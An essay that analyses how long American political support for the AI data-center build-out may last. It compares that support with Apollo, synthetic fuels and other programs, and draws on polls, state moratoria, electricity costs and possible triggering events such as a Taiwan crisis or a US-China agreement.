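Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the economy, Axios reports. Apollo took about 0.4 percent a year, according to Lawfare, so the AI build-out is about five times as large relative to the economy. Congress never has to approve most of the AI money, which favors a long life, since the older programs that didn't depend on yearly funding went longest before a cut.

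Private funding also removes a traditional opponent, because fiscal conservatives have less to object to when taxpayers aren't paying for the buildings. The Heritage Foundation wanted the government to stop paying for commercial synthetic fuel plants and helped kill the Clinch River reactor. Heritage's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* now calls data centers a critically important part of America's technological arsenal.

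Private money can leave faster than public money, though. Exxon abandoned its shale project two years before Congress made its first large cut to synthetic fuels. Six of the largest data center companies have made nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments and owe about the same amount on leases, according to Axios. Ferguson calculates that earning a 10 percent return on $9 trillion invested over five years, the top of his range, would take about $2.7 trillion in yearly revenue, which he calls ambitious. At the bottom of his range, $4 trillion, it would take $1.2 trillion. If investors lost confidence, the companies might cite the AI race in asking Washington for help, and Congress would then have to vote on the cost after all.

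Whether companies can build elsewhere also depends on how many places refuse. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and puts blocked projects at between 8 and 20 percent of one year's spending. But in the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Four quarters like that would total $520 billion, about two-thirds of the $785 billion that Moody's expects the six largest builders to spend in 2026.

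That comparison overstates the damage, because a project's price covers several years of spending and some of the delayed projects will still open. Moody's considers the chip shortage a tighter near-term limit. Still, Fortune (2026) is probably right that a thousand reasonable local objections can add up to a national constraint, and the forecast that politics doesn't matter looks weaker than it did when Lichtenberg was writing in May.

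### A close rival and no end date

The national security argument should last longer for AI than it did for Apollo, because the rival is only months behind. The Soviet Union hid its moon rocket, so Americans saw little to alarm them after 1966. Chinese companies publish their AI models, and anyone can try them.

The lack of a finish line could help or hurt political support for AI. Apollo lost its protection when it succeeded, and nothing similar can happen to AI unless people agree on what winning would be. But Apollo also benefited from its deadline, because Johnson didn't want to break a public promise with a date on it. The Cipher Brief recalls Kennedy's promise in arguing that a race needs a finish line. No president has set one for AI, so none has Johnson's reason to protect the program.

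Just Security argues that the country that spreads AI through its schools, factories and armed forces will gain most, and that this may not be the country with the best models. If officials agreed, they would still want AI but would have less reason to hurry. The race argument could then weaken while support for the technology continued.

### Bills, vetoes and fear

Of the differences between AI and the older programs, the monthly electricity bill most clearly weakens the national security argument. People paid for Apollo through income tax, and for the oil quotas and the ethanol mandate through fuel prices, so the costs were hard to see. In July 2026 Representative Kathy Castor (2026) said in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* that average electric bills had risen more than 18 percent in a year and a half. Fuel and grid repairs explain much of that increase, but people can still blame data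 centers for it.

In June, Fortune (2026) reported a Pew finding that living close to a data center has little effect on what people think of it. This counts against the simplest version of the visible-cost idea, because most opponents must be reacting to what they have heard rather than to anything near their homes. It also means that fixing the problem with people's bills might not calm them quickly.

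Washington is trying to get AI companies to pay for the power plants and lines they need. If they really paid for all of them, AI would become more like the ethanol mandate, whose costs are real but hard to trace. The national security argument for AI might then last much longer than now seems likely.

Apollo's opponents had to persuade Congress, whereas opponents of a data center can often go to a zoning board. Executives fear that local refusals will let China win the AI race. Zhang (2026), in *Democracy vs data centers*, disagrees and describes China's own building drive as a warning, with far too much capacity and many canceled projects. On that view, local resistance limits waste. If Zhang is right, refusals by American towns may weaken the country less than executives fear, but they still slow construction.

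AI should be better protected than the moon program was because so many people use it themselves. So far, personal use seems to protect the technology more than the data centers. In an October 2026 CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55 percent of Trump's "MAGA" supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27 percent wanted a pause. Yet only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of home, and 40 percent would oppose one. The closest older case is GPS, which became almost impossible to switch off once drivers relied on it. A country that uses AI every day probably won't ban it, but daily use doesn't give any particular town a reason to host a data center.

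Fear of the technology itself sets AI apart from Apollo, which many Americans found expensive or dull but few found frightening. In August, Pew found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to Axios. Adults under 30 were slightly more worried than average, mainly about jobs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to want it regulated, whatever their political ideology.

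Fear doesn't always work against a program. Nuclear weapons have frightened people for eighty years, but Americans have kept paying for them because they also feared the other side's weapons. Clinch River is a more troubling precedent for AI's backers, where fear of spreading nuclear weapons outweighed fear of an energy shortage. The heads of the leading laboratories made a similar case in September when they asked for a slowdown. Trump rejected it, but another president might accept it.

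### Four to six years from when?

To apply the older intervals to AI, we need a launch date, and there are two reasonable choices. One is January 21, 2025, when Trump and the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers. That announcement is the closest AI has come to Kennedy's speech of May 1961. The other choice is late 2022, when Biden imposed the first chip controls on China and, a few weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

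The first binding cut came four years after launch for synthetic fuels and six for Apollo. The table shows each date with those intervals added, and the same calculation for other groups of programs.

| Programs used for comparison | Years to first binding cut | Counting from late 2022 | Counting from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fuels and Apollo | 4 to 6 | Late 2026 to late 2028 | Early 2029 to early 2031 |
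| Ethanol mandate and oil quotas, which had no yearly funding | 10 to 14 | Late 2032 to late 2036 | Early 2035 to early 2039 |
| All eight earlier programs | 3 to 14 | Late 2025 to late 2036 | Early 2028 to early 2039 |

The start date affects the prediction as much as the choice between Apollo and synthetic fuels does. If the count starts with ChatGPT, the window for a cut opened in November 2026, the month Democrats won Congress. If it starts with Stargate, the window opens in January 2029, when the next president takes office. Someone could therefore choose a start date to support either the prediction that a cut could come at any moment or the prediction that none will come under Trump.

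The choice of which program to compare AI with matters even more. AI's private funding makes it resemble the ethanol mandate, which went ten years without a cut, but its effect on household bills and its noise make it resemble the SST. No formula can determine how much weight each resemblance deserves.

Two cases are too few to establish four to six years as the likely range. Even if we generously assume that AI's interval comes from the same mix of causes as the other two, it is equally likely to be the shortest, middle or longest of the three. It therefore has only a one in three chance of falling between synthetic fuels and Apollo. By the same reasoning, a ninth program's interval would have a seven in nine chance of falling between the shortest and longest of the eight. But for AI that range runs from 2028 to 2039, even if we are sure about the start date.

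Even those odds are too good, because they assume that the eight programs are a fair sample and that AI resembles them. Most of the eight are famous because they ended in a dispute. Ferguson also expects the United States to build AI that matches people at nearly everything before China does. If that happened within the next few years, it would change the politics of AI far more than any event changed the politics of oil shale.

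The date of the first cut also depends on what counts as a cut. The table covers the federal government, but Lichtenberg counts six projects canceled in 2024, presumably for much the same local reasons as the later ones. On the strictest reading of "permission", the first cut therefore came before Stargate began.

### Towns first, the Pentagon last

Local consent to new data centers is now failing. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers, although governors and legislators were hesitant to go as far as New York.

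State support for data centers began to weaken in 2026, sooner after Stargate than any of the older programs would suggest. On July 14, about 18 months after the Stargate announcement, New York Governor Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing some permits for any data center that could use 50 megawatts or more. The order lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner (2026) notes that the order has no fixed end date. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul's desk by early December.

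New York's action is the best candidate for AI's first binding cut above the local level, with a large reservation. The state has hardly any data centers (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*), so it gave up much less than Virginia would have.

States that want data centers have generally tightened their terms rather than rejected the industry. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 32 percent of the data center bills it reviewed in the summer of 2025 would have created or increased incentives, compared with 11 percent of new bills a year later. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted in 2025 about a $20 billion Amazon plan, then imposed strict new requirements on developers in August 2026 while his opponent was campaigning to halt development.

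After the November elections, *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) classified 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor as supporting a data center ban or moratorium, and another 20 as wanting regulation or conditions. Some of the 12 will find that they lack the power, or the votes in the legislature, to enact one. Conditions look like the more common outcome in the large markets, and a state can attach many of them before companies leave.

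Federal support has held, but on new terms. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make state regulators consider charging data centers for the costs they cause (*Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026). The bill would require regulators only to consider such charges, which probably helps explain the unanimous vote. On October 21, two weeks before the election, Trump posted that he had "mandated" that large new data centers make their own electricity. Talking Points Memo, in a critical account titled *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot*, could not tell what legal force the word had.

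The same article quotes a more important concession from John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, who said in September that data centers shouldn't go where they lack local support. Trump's race argument implies that the country needs the sites whether or not the neighbors agree, so it conflicts with the local veto Thune had accepted. But Congress is a long way from a ban. Data Center Watch found that 61 of 393 winning congressional candidates, or 16 percent, supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. A federal cut before 2029 would probably have to be small or attached to something else Trump wanted.

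Military spending on AI should last longest. The Pentagon announced a strategy for an "AI-first warfighting force" in January 2026, and its costs sit in the defense budget, where few people would notice them. Missile defense and the nuclear arsenal both survived the loss of their main enemy, though in smaller forms. The government's finances may be the limit. Ferguson notes that the United States has spent more on interest than on defense since 2024 and is on course to spend twice as much by 2036. Apollo lost funding to a war that cost more than planned, and military AI could lose funding to the national debt even if no one rejects the argument for it.

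### Events that would reset the clock

A Chinese breakthrough could sustain the race argument for several more years if Americans cared about it and, as with Sputnik, thought they could still catch up. The Space Review's *If China returns to the Moon first, will Americans care?* imagines a Chinese landing in 2030 that gets a few days of attention on social media and cable television, then drops out of the news. Public interest in a Chinese model with better test scores might fade just as quickly, though DeepSeek's R1 did alarm Washington in 2025.

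An attack using AI would be much harder to ignore, and its political effect would depend on whose AI was used. Ferguson worries about new biological weapons and an assault on the national payments system. Treasury Secretary Bessent told an interviewer that losing the AI race would mean "game over" and warned of something ten times worse than Covid. If investigators traced an attack to China, the argument for racing would probably be as strong as at any time since 2022. If the attacker had used an American model, the better precedent would be India's nuclear test of 1974, which relied on American help and led Carter to freeze the Clinch River reactor. Because open models are only months behind the best ones, officials might never establish whose model was used, and both supporters and opponents of racing would cite the attack as evidence for their position.

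A crisis over Taiwan would strengthen the security argument for AI by making the threat from China obvious, but it would also leave companies short of the chips they need to fill the data centers. Ferguson suggests that China might start collecting customs duties on the island's imports and dare the United States to object, which would put the supply of the most advanced chips in doubt without an invasion.

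A binding agreement with China would do the most to weaken the race argument, and Ferguson thinks this is a good time for one. The Soviet Union put off serious arms talks until it had caught up, but China is behind and has reason to want limits now. He proposes that the United States and China stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb.

An agreement of that kind might not affect the race. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* points out that the contest in space also produced the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit but did not restrict the race to the moon, and Apollo's crews landed there two years later. To remove the reason to hurry, an AI agreement would have to limit how fast each country builds, which the current talks don't cover.
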